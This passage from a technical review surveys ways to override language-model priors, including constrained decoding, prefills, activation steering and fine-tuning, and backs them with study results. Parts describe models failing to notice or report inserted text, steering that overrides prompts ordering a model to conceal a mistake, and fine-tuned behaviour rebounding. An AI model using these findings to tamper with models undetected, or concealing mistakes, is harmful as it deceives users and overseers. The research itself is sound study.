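Other early results suggested that the decoder was not the main cause of the lower accuracy. With no decoding constraint, Claude 3 Haiku solved 87% of school arithmetic problems when prompted for JSON in general terms and 23% when the prompt listed the exact fields, with large differences between wordings. Tam and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini scored higher when the system enforced a fixed set of fields (91.7%) than when they only asked for a format (87.2%), though free-form answers scored highest (94.6%).

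*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, by giving ten models the same prompt with and without a grammar constraint. The tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect was already present without the constraint.

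The table shows changes from free-form accuracy, averaged over the three reasoning tasks, the formats and several versions of the prompt.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change when the prompt asks for a format | Change when software also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
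| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Some effects of the constraint were much larger than the averages. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points on maths when the prompt asked for JSON and 22.8 when the software enforced it. Still, the constraint raised the share of validly formatted answers from 56% to 92% while accuracy barely changed, so formatting failures did not cause the wrong answers.

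Length seems to be part of the explanation. In about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71% of the structured answers were shorter than their free-form counterparts. Right answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made the response much shorter or much longer than usual. Asking for JSON overrides the model's usual format, but it also seems to trigger another convention, which is to keep the working brief.

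When Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it, the three newer closed models lost almost no performance and on average improved slightly. Most of the gain came from the logic puzzles, where a field for reasoning may have encouraged more careful work. These models are small and predate the current generation. Their makers do not publish enough about the training to explain the improvement, but the result shows that asking for a format does not have to reduce performance.

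Masking tokens to enforce a grammar can evidently push a model into text very unlike what it would normally write. When GPT-5.4-nano had to follow an XML grammar, its accuracy on maths fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Enforcing JSON caused no such collapse. With the same XML prompt and grammar, GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars.

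### A constraint that never hurts

A theorem in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) seems to contradict the research on distortion. It shows that masking cannot make a right answer less likely if four conditions hold: the prompt is the same with and without the mask, any reasoning before the answer is also the same, the constraint allows the right answer, and an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

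The proof follows directly from the masking formula. At each step, masking divides the probability of an allowed token by *Z*. Over a whole answer of *T* tokens:

*p*(right answer with masking) = *p*(right answer without masking) / (*Z*₁ · *Z*₂ · … · *Z*_T)

Each *Z* is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability of the right answer, and raises it whenever the model gave some probability to a forbidden token along the way. If the model's top choice at every step already spells out the right answer, greedy decoding will still produce it, because the mask removes none of those tokens.

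The railway form shows how the theorem can hold even when the distortion occurs. Suppose the passenger wants York. At the first step the mask removes nothing, so *Z* is 1. After "York" it removes ", England" and similar endings, so *Z* is 0.9. The probability of the right answer rises from 9% to 10% (0.09 / 0.9), as the theorem requires. But on the path to New Malden the second *Z* is only 0.01, so that answer's probability rises from 0.9% to 90%.

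The two results compare masking with different baselines. The theorem uses all the answers from free generation, counting the 90% that are invalid as failures, and masking does one point better. Research on distortion uses only the valid answers, 91% of which are York, and masking does 81 points worse. Masking also makes failures harder to notice. Without the mask, the form rejects "New York" and the passenger can try again, but with it the form accepts a ticket to New Malden and gives no sign of an error.

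Nguyen and colleagues tested the theorem with ten open models of up to 27 billion parameters, using an eleventh to convert answers in the two-step process. With the prompt held constant, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained decoding, whereas Lee and colleagues found a small loss. Scoring probably explains much of the difference. When an answer did not parse, Lee and colleagues searched the text for it anyway, and a language model graded the maths. Nguyen and colleagues gave such answers no marks, even if they were valid JSON inside the code-block markers that chat models often add. Under that rule, constrained decoding raised Gemma-2-9B's score on school arithmetic in JSON from 0% to 86.7%. The appropriate scoring depends on whether the answers go to a person, who can read bad formatting, or to a program that cannot.

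In some tests, the two teams also constrained the reasoning, and the theorem offers no guarantee in that case. A constraint on reasoning can remove good lines of thought as well as bad ones. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition maths by 6.6%.

Enforcing a format alone made little difference to models that already followed it. Enforcing a known property of the answer helped more. In the task with four names, requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised Llama-3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". With the length requirement, it answered "oyaa".

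In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but blocked both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". The models mostly chose words with the right meaning, but accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points. The prompt still asked for the blocked labels, so listing the permitted words instead might reduce the loss.

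### Reasoning first, formatting second

If the required format interferes with a model's reasoning, the model can reason first and format the answer afterward. Tam and colleagues found that answering in prose and then converting the answer gave nearly the same accuracy as prose alone for most models. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this method significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model write a reasoning trace before a structured answer produced a larger gain, 9.2 points, but significantly worsened 11 combinations.

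The two-step process also helped with writing. Asking Qwen3-32B to write directly in LaTeX lowered its quality score by 6.8 points. The loss remained when the researchers removed the markup before grading, so the prose itself was worse. Writing freely and then converting to LaTeX reduced the loss to half a point. A reasoning trace did not help writing in the same way, and sometimes the loss grew.

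Converting an answer takes a second call to a model and roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint only to the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens. On the names task, Llama-3-8B scored 2.0% when the constraint covered the whole output, 71.0% when it covered only the final answer, and 71.3% with a separate conversion step. Larger models gained much less. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% with everything in JSON and 95.7% with free reasoning first.

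None of this removes the distortion within the final answer, but it makes the distortion less likely to matter. After a page of working that ends in "York", the model should give "York" a probability close to 1 at the start of the field, so the mask will have little effect.

### Amplifying an instruction

Masking requires a rule that software can check token by token. There is no such rule for "take π to be 462" or "skip the letter D". Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, instead reweight every token by comparing two versions of the prompt. The first is the full prompt. The second omits the instruction and keeps the rest, so the logits it produces reflect mainly the prior. The software combines the two sets of logits before choosing each token:

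*L* = *L*(full) + *α* · (*L*(full) − *L*(without the instruction))

The difference in brackets is the effect of the instruction, and *α* sets how much more of it to add. In the dash example, the instruction raised the comma's logit by 2, which gave it a probability of only 13%. Setting *α* = 1 doubles the instruction's effect on the logit and raises the probability to 53%, while *α* = 2 triples the effect and raises the probability to 89%.

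Douglas and colleagues justify the formula by treating the model as a mixture of two predictors, one that uses the whole prompt and one driven by the most recent text. Some value of *α* would then recover the first predictor exactly. Nobody knows that value in advance, and larger values also amplify errors.

They tested eleven models, from GPT-2 to Mixtral 8x7B, on three tasks from the 2022 inverse scaling contest and one task of their own. The table gives the chance of a correct completion, averaged over the eleven models.

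| Task | Ordinary decoding | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a redefined word or symbol | 57.1% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| Repeat a sentence that itself contains an instruction | 69.0% | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| End an alternating series unexpectedly | 8.0% | 16.2% | 22.7% |
| Write a familiar sequence with one change | 20.7% | 29.2% | 37.8% |

With *α* = 2, results improved in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. Douglas and colleagues report a mean gain of 30 percentage points, but their results for individual models show an average gain of about 15. They also report a median improvement of 40%, which is relative to each model's starting score. Even after improving, the models usually failed the two hardest tasks.

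The method can only multiply an effect the instruction already has. In one of the paper's examples, a model recites the alphabet after being told to skip the next letter but one. It gave "U" a probability of 0.98 with the instruction and 0.99 without it. If all the other letters are treated as a single alternative, an *α* of 2 would lower the 0.98 only to about 0.92. The formula would also worsen the result when an instruction backfires, as some word bans did in Rana's experiment.

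The user also needs access to the logits and has to run the model on two prompts for every token. The instruction must be separable from the material it applies to. Douglas and colleagues tried a version that avoids this split by comparing the full prompt with one that adds a general request to consider only the latest instructions, but it gained less than one point on average. They did not test current models, where the gains may be smaller because newer models follow contrary instructions more often.

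## Prefilled text and activation steering

Masking and reweighting change the logits after the network computes them, while prefills and activation steering act earlier. A prefill supplies the start of the response for the model to continue. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations at every token without inserting any text. Both can produce output that the prior makes unlikely, but the model sometimes returns to its default partway through the answer.

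### Continuing someone else's words

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The text normally ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. With a prefill, the developer adds words after that marker. Nothing in the input marks these words as the developer's, so the model continues much as if it had written them itself.

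Prefilling the start of a response skips the point where the prior is often strongest. If a model opens 98% of its answers with a friendly sentence, prefilling a single opening brace skips that sentence and starts the JSON. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older page of developer documentation, recommended the technique for skipping preambles, enforcing formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play.

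A prefill fixes only the words it contains, so the model can still return to its usual behavior in any later sentence. If each of 20 sentences independently has a 3% chance of this, the chance that it happens at least once in the answer is about 46%.

### Indie games or blockbusters

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandon prefilled text and whether they can tell that someone else supplied it. They chose trivial subjects because a model that abandons a harmful prefill may be refusing the content, whether or not it recognizes the text as foreign.

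GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions with two options, such as "indie games or blockbuster games?", and seven paraphrases of each. The team kept a question for a given model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 passed this test on 652 questions, so the results describe its firmer preferences and leave out more than half the original list. The researchers then inserted text in one of three places:

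- In the reasoning, they supplied the start of a train of thought that leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence.
- In the answer, they supplied roughly the first 25 words, also cut off mid-sentence.
- In the conversation history, they invented a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice.

Another model judged which option the answer finally favoured. In a follow-up question, the tested model had to say, without reasoning first, whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

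When the inserted reasoning argued for the option that Opus 4.5 does not normally choose, the model reverted to its usual choice in 48.6% of cases. Its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion was 67.6%. This is the average of the share of inserted texts it flagged and the share of untouched texts it accepted, so guessing would score 50%. Since Opus 4.5 never flagged an untouched text, it must have flagged about 35% of the inserted ones.

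Opus 4.5 usually reverted without openly correcting the earlier text. In one example, the prefill praised colour-coded folders and stopped just before a verb. Opus 4.5 finished the sentence, then wrote "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". Across the three kinds of insertion, 63% of its reversions contained phrases like "actually" or "on reflection", 40% included a change of position with no acknowledgement, and 27% openly corrected the earlier text.

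### Flagging the text and abandoning it

Detection and reversion rates had a correlation of only 0.08 across all eight models, the three kinds of insertion and both directions of argument. If models reverted because they had identified the text as foreign, the conditions with the most detection should also have had the most reversion.

Reverting to the usual choice and flagging the inserted text seem to depend on different features of the text. The odds that Opus 4.5 would end up opposing the inserted text were about 32 times higher when the text argued against its usual choice than when it argued for it, while the odds of flagging the text were only 1.7 times higher. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold, but reversion hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash did not respond to style this way, and four of the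 eight models almost never flagged anything. Reversion therefore looks like an ordinary effect of the model's prior, which doesn't require the model to be aware of tampering.

The low correlation does not show that the two responses are unrelated within a single conversation. The figures for Opus 4.5 with inserted reasoning imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Reverted | Followed the inserted text |
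|---|---|---|
| Flagged it | 24% | 11% |
| Did not flag it | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.5 reverted in about two-thirds of the cases where it flagged tampering and in fewer than two-fifths of the others. But the researchers asked about tampering after the answer, so the reversion may have caused the detection. An answer that contradicts the reasoning before it is good evidence that something is wrong, and Opus 4.5 sometimes gave such contradictions as its reason for flagging.

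Detection also depends on how the researchers ask. In a separate run, letting Opus 4.5 reason before giving its verdict raised its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72% to 96%. However, 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted reasoning mentioned structural oddities, mainly the visible tag that marked the start of the reasoning. The researchers used this tag because the interface did not allow prefills in the model's real reasoning, and Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a tag when answering a casual question. Much of its success in this condition may therefore be an artefact of the experiment.

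A warning at the start of the conversation that some text might be inserted raised reversion by 17 to 45 percentage points. The warning also told the model not to let foreign text steer it, so some of the increase is just the model following that instruction.

Models rarely comment on prefilled text unless a question or warning prompts them to. Wang and colleagues also replaced assistant turns in 2,772 existing conversations and tested 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at detecting the replacements. Given a replaced turn and an original one, it would rate the replaced turn as more suspicious about 80% of the time. Yet when the user only asked the models to continue, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever volunteered that a turn was not theirs, and they rarely did. When a prefill fails, the developer will usually see the model change course without explaining why.

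### Whether models recognise their own text

A model could also react to foreign text without reporting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum is over all tokens, and entropy is measured in nats. A choice between a dash with probability 0.98 and a comma with probability 0.02 has an entropy of 0.10. The four continuations of "So long and thanks for", with probabilities from 0.08 to 0.44, have an entropy of 1.21.

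Post-trained models had three to four times lower entropy on text they had generated than on other text. Some of that gap comes from comparing chat answers with web pages. A fairer test measured five models' entropy on their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, even when all five wrote as pirates. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference on the same texts.

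The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, where the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. In OLMo-3-32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers extended it to text elsewhere in the prompt.

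"Recognise" is a strong word for how a model responds to its own text. That text consists of tokens to which the model assigned high probability, and unsurprising input tends to make the next prediction more confident, even in a base model. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was. Steering the activations along this representation changed the entropy, so surprise explains at least part of the effect. They could not identify all the other causes.

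Surprise may also explain what a contrary prefill does. When asked to "think of a food", a post-trained model tends to settle on a particular food before it writes anything, whereas a base model's choices vary widely. When the researchers prefilled "Haggis is" after that request, the post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the user had asked about haggis, while the base model's was lower. Higher entropy leaves more probability for alternatives, which might make reversion easier, but the experiment did not measure reversion.

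Explicit reports of a prefill seem to depend on a different mechanism. As a model reads a prompt, it stores information about each token and uses it when processing later tokens. The researchers let Llama-3.1-70B answer the open request freely, then replaced the stored information about the user's question with that from "Describe haggis". The model then reported a prefill that had not happened. When the answer to the open request did begin with a prefill about haggis, the same replacement stopped the model from reporting it, and this held in all five subjects tested. In both cases the replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, so the model apparently compares the question with the answer only when it has to say whether there was a prefill. The part of the replacement along the surprise directions had no effect on what the model reported. This helps explain how a model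 can react to foreign text yet deny that any is present, although these tests used an older model and very simple prompts.

### Which services still accept prefills

Anthropic's newest models do not accept prefills. The documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 states that a prefilled assistant message returns an error, and advises developers to use instructions in the system prompt instead. The migration guide for Fable 5.1 describes the same behaviour in that model and in Fable 5. The smaller Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can also return this error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

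The restriction began earlier, with the 4.6 generation. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog for agent-building software, notes that conversations ending in an assistant turn had been failing silently, so the software now adds a user message to the end of them. Opus 4.5, the main subject of the experiment on games and folders, is thus among the last Claude models to accept a prefill.

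Inventing or rewriting earlier turns has also become harder. Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back with each new message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Fable 5.2 rejects a request if the developer has changed anything before one of these blocks. This is meant to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train rival models. Several other recent Claude models apply the check only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. A developer can still edit the conversation by letting the interface drop the affected blocks, but the model then continues without that reasoning.

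Support for prefilling is inconsistent elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider from 14 laboratories, and 23 continued an unfinished sentence in all three trials, including models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The others failed at least once, for example by starting over with a greeting. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights controls the whole input and can prefill any text.

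### Adding a direction at every token

Steering needs the same kind of access, because it changes numbers inside the network. At a chosen layer, each token has a list of activations **h**. The software replaces it with:

**h**′ = **h** + *α* · **v**

Here **v** is the steering vector, which sets the direction of the change, and *α* sets its strength. The later layers then process **h**′ as usual. Because the software repeats the addition at every token, the steering stays equally strong throughout the answer, whereas a prefill becomes a smaller part of the context as the answer grows.

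The direction can come from subtracting average activations, as in the example of texts with and without dashes, from a classifier trained to separate two kinds of answer, or from a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that breaks activations down into many features. Each feature has its own direction, and some features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as cooking terms.

The strength is harder to choose. A small *α* has almost no effect, and a large one makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense. The useful range differs between directions, layers and models, so engineers have to find it by trial and error.

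### Recovery while the push continues

Alex McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a steered model sometimes reverts even while the steering continues. (The earlier work on inverse scaling was by a different McKenzie and another team.) They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while using directions from a sparse autoencoder to steer them towards unrelated subjects. For each direction, they adjusted the strength until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question, compared with an average of about 90 without steering.

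In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second lost marks for a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the steering still had some effect.

The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted an answer only if the model explicitly started again and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in about half of those, for a rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, all stayed below 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering.

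Size may not explain the difference between models. Only one large model was tested, and the team chose its steering layer partly because recoveries were easier to see there. The count also misses answers that return to the question without explicitly acknowledging the change. Still, the result does not depend on sparse autoencoders, since directions from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

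The model recovered most often at steering strengths just below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left it less to correct, and stronger steering made the text so repetitive that the model rarely recovered. Steering therefore gave complete control over the output only when it was strong enough to ruin the answer.

A prompt can make steering less effective. Telling a steered Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself straying raised its rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. An engineer who steers a model towards an unusual style should check the system prompt for similar instructions.

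### Does recovery require self-monitoring?

A model that suddenly writes "wait" in the middle of a steered answer may be monitoring its internal state and detecting the interference. A simpler explanation is that it is responding to the off-topic text it has already written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and prefilled them into the same model with steering switched off.

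The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the prefill, while a steered model answering the same questions restarted in 2% to 3%. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even when there is no interference for the model to detect. Continued steering seems to make restarts rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

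The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison used only questions that had produced long off-topic answers, which excludes cases where the steered model corrected itself early. In the main experiment, the steered model's restart rate was 7.4%, close to the lower end of the unsteered range. But the conclusion that a restart needs no internal monitor does not depend on which rate was higher.

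Staying on the subject afterwards is harder to explain, because the push continues. A simple possibility is that the new, relevant text keeps the model on course. The researchers tested this with 447 recoveries, scoring only the text that followed:

| Start of the answer | Average score of what followed under steering |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| Relevant text of the same length as the correction, written without steering | 30.4 |
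| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Relevant text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal process that counters the steering, or from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary relevant text. Selection could also contribute, because the third row contains only answers already known to have recovered, while the second contains fresh attempts that may or may not recover.

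The team found 26 features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Switching them off cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce it. But about half of the 26 were at least as active in relevant answers as in irrelevant ones, whereas a simple detector of off-topic text would be more active in irrelevant ones. The results suggest that the features help produce corrections, but the evidence that they monitor the model's state is weak.

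### What steering costs, and how to reduce it

Engineers usually want steering to change one trait and leave the rest of the answer intact. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) measures the side effects of steering on Llama-3.3-70B. System prompts instructed the model to conceal a mistake it had made at work, or to be dismissive towards someone in distress, while steering pushed it towards honesty or compassion. This is a demanding test because the steering had to overcome an explicit instruction.

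The standard method adds the same vector to every token, including tokens that already have the desired property. The team compared it with two selective methods. Both measure each token's position *ρ* along the steering direction and act only if *ρ* falls below a boundary *m*, which a classifier places between the two kinds of answer. One moves the token to a fixed target *s*. The other reflects it across the boundary:

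*ρ*′ = *s* (target method)

*ρ*′ = *ρ* + 2*α*(*m* − *ρ*) (mirror method)

Suppose the boundary is 0, the target is 4 and the mirror method's *α* is 1. A token at −3 moves to 4 under the target method and to 3 under the mirror method. A token at −0.1 moves to 4 under the target method but only to 0.1 under the mirror method. A token at 2 stays at 2 under both, whereas a fixed push of 5 would move it to 7.

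The table gives scores out of 100 from a language model acting as judge. Coherence covers fluency, structure and grammar.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary system prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| With a fixed push | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| With the target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| With the mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |
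| Favourable system prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |

All three methods overcame most of the instruction's effect, though none matched a prompt that asked for the desired behaviour. The team chose settings that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence score, so an engineer should expect lower coherence from a first attempt. With a fixed push towards compassion, coherence fell sharply at later layers and high strengths, and answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

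Steering only the generated tokens, and not those in the prompt, preserved slightly more coherence in most cases but lowered the honesty scores to between 38 and 42. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from changing how the model processes the instruction.

Coherence scores also don't capture some of the damage. Even at its best settings, the fixed push lowered results on three tests of general ability, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It also caused the most repetition in long conversations, and with compassion steering, the model's coherence declined over ten turns. The mirror method preserved ability best and caused the least repetition, but its effect on the trait was somewhat weaker. None of these tests measures whether other traits changed along with the intended one. Herbster and colleagues cite evidence that they often do, and that some single directions are linked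 to broad misbehaviour.

The selective methods work well only if the boundary is well placed. For honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, activations from neutral text, such as ordinary exam questions, fell near or below the boundary. The target method therefore moved many tokens that had nothing to do with honesty, and general ability dropped. The mirror method was less sensitive to this problem because it barely moves tokens just below the boundary.

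## Fine-tuning against a prior and how long the change lasts

Fine-tuning builds the new behaviour into the weights, whereas developers have to apply a prefill or a steering vector again for every answer. Fine-tuning can override strong priors, but the model may lose other skills, and later training can quickly undo the change.

### What one example does to the weights

Fine-tuning usually minimises the same loss as pretraining, the negative logarithm of each token's probability. For each small batch of examples, the software calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

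Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use a simple form of the gradient for the logits:

gradient for a token's logit = model's probability − target probability

A surprising example changes the model much more than an expected one. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each token's logit is the token's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. Suppose the example has a comma where the model gives a dash a probability of 0.98 and a comma 0.02. The gradient is −0.98 for the comma and +0.98 for the dash, so training raises the comma's logit and lowers the dash's. If the example had contained the expected dash, both gradients would have been 0.02 in size, or 49 times smaller.

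A model uses the same weights for all its predictions, so a large update to change one can affect others. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model trained on a text in which "vermilion" is the colour of joy. Afterwards, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. The less likely a keyword was before training, the more it spread to unrelated answers, and this happened mainly when its probability had been below about one in a thousand.

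A token can be unlikely because the model is unsure or because it confidently expects something else. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a confident conflict, such as when the training example contains "truncated icosahedron" but the model expects "ball". Ignoring tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy during fine-tuning prevented most of the usual damage to general skills.

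Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the gradient, but the difference in size at the logits is moderate. If 49 other tokens shared the remaining 0.98 of the probability equally, the gradient's length would be 0.99, compared with 1.39 when the dash has all of it. The gradient's direction may matter more, because in a confident conflict the whole downward push falls on one token, which the model may have had good reason to favour in other contexts.

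### Supervised examples and rewards

Developers can use supervised fine-tuning to train a model on examples it considers very unlikely, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. Diao and colleagues found that tokens in a model's own attempts either had a high probability or came at points where the model was unsure, so they rarely contradicted a confident prediction.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier knowledge and skills much better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's output distribution on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Many different distributions can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original,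 which may explain why it does less damage.

The same tendency limits reinforcement learning's use for overrides. Training can reward a comma that appears 2% of the time, but a comma with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear, so training could rarely reward it. A complete override is also a large change, whatever the method. A model that always writes the comma has a divergence of ln(1/0.02), or 3.9, from the original at that position. Reinforcement learning can at most leave the rest of the text closer to the original.

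### The elasticity theory

A company that fine-tunes a model to avoid dashes may later train it again for another purpose. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the model will then tend to return to its pretrained behaviour. They call this property elasticity and derive it from data compression.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because an efficient code uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a token of probability *p*. The expected dash takes 0.03 bits and the unexpected comma takes 5.6. Lowering the loss is therefore equivalent to compressing the training data into fewer bits.

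A model of limited size cannot compress all its data perfectly. In the theory, it learns an average of its datasets, weighted by their sizes:

*p* = (*p*₁ · |*D*₁| + *p*₂ · |*D*₂|) / (|*D*₁| + |*D*₂|)

Here *D*₁ is the pretraining data and *D*₂ the much smaller fine-tuning data. Ji and colleagues then add a third dataset, smaller still, and prove that the model compresses both *D*₁ and *D*₂ less well. Compression worsens faster for *D*₂, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes, so if *D*₁ is 1,000 times larger, the fit to *D*₂ worsens about 1,000 times as fast. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both springs, but the one representing *D*₂ is weaker and stretches further.

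The theory predicts resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution when someone fine-tunes it. Rebound means that the further fine-tuning has moved a model from its pretrained state, the faster the model returns when new training pushes it back.

The theorem is hard to apply literally because it treats the model as having learned from all the datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and has far more influence than the size of its dataset suggests. If every dash became a comma in a fine-tuning set 1,000 times smaller than the pretraining data, the averaging formula would raise the comma's probability only from 2% to 2.1%, much less than real fine-tuning does. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation.

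### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They collected each saved version's answers, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones (inverse training) and earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward training).

Inverse training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. The researchers take this as evidence that moving back towards the pretrained model is easier. However, each comparison used two different sets of answers, and the earlier version's answers may have been easier to predict. The later version had also received more training on similar material. Either difference could lower the loss without any pull towards pretraining.

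To test for rebound, the researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The models continued other reviews from their first few words, and a classifier measured the share of positive continuations. Models trained on more positive reviews started with a higher share, but it fell faster after a little negative training before the decline slowed.

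Larger models showed a stronger effect. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama showed the same pattern as its pretraining increased from 2.0 to 2.5 to 3.0 trillion tokens. These results fit the theory, but larger models may learn faster from any new data, including negative reviews. The range of pretraining volumes was also narrow.

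### Is the theory necessary?

Training on negative reviews teaches a model to write negatively, so its score can fall without any spring-like effect. Ordinary training can also explain some, but not all, of why the most positive models fall fastest, depending on where the models start. In the simplest case, with only two possible outputs and a positive share of *S*, each small step towards the negative output lowers *S* by an amount proportional to *S*²(1 − *S*), which is largest when *S* is two-thirds. A model at 65% would therefore fall faster than one at 50%, but a model at 95% would at first fall more slowly than one at 80%.

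Huang and colleagues extend the rule to complete answers and divide the change into a driving force determined by the new training data and a rebound force determined by the model's current probabilities. The size of the pretraining data is not a term in either force. They predict a stronger rebound when fine-tuning has concentrated the model's probability on a narrow range of answers.

To test this, researchers trained models to give safe replies, using datasets that ranged from one fixed template to many styles. Among models with the same safety score, those trained on narrower data lost the behaviour faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The elasticity formula includes the size of the data but has no separate term for its variety.

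Another experiment tested whether rebound restores the original model. Huang and colleagues trained models on positive film reviews, then on negative ones until the models' scores returned to the pretrained level, and then on positive ones again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the positive style. The same happened when the positive and negative reviews were swapped. The models' weights had therefore kept something from the first stage even after their scores returned to the pretrained level.

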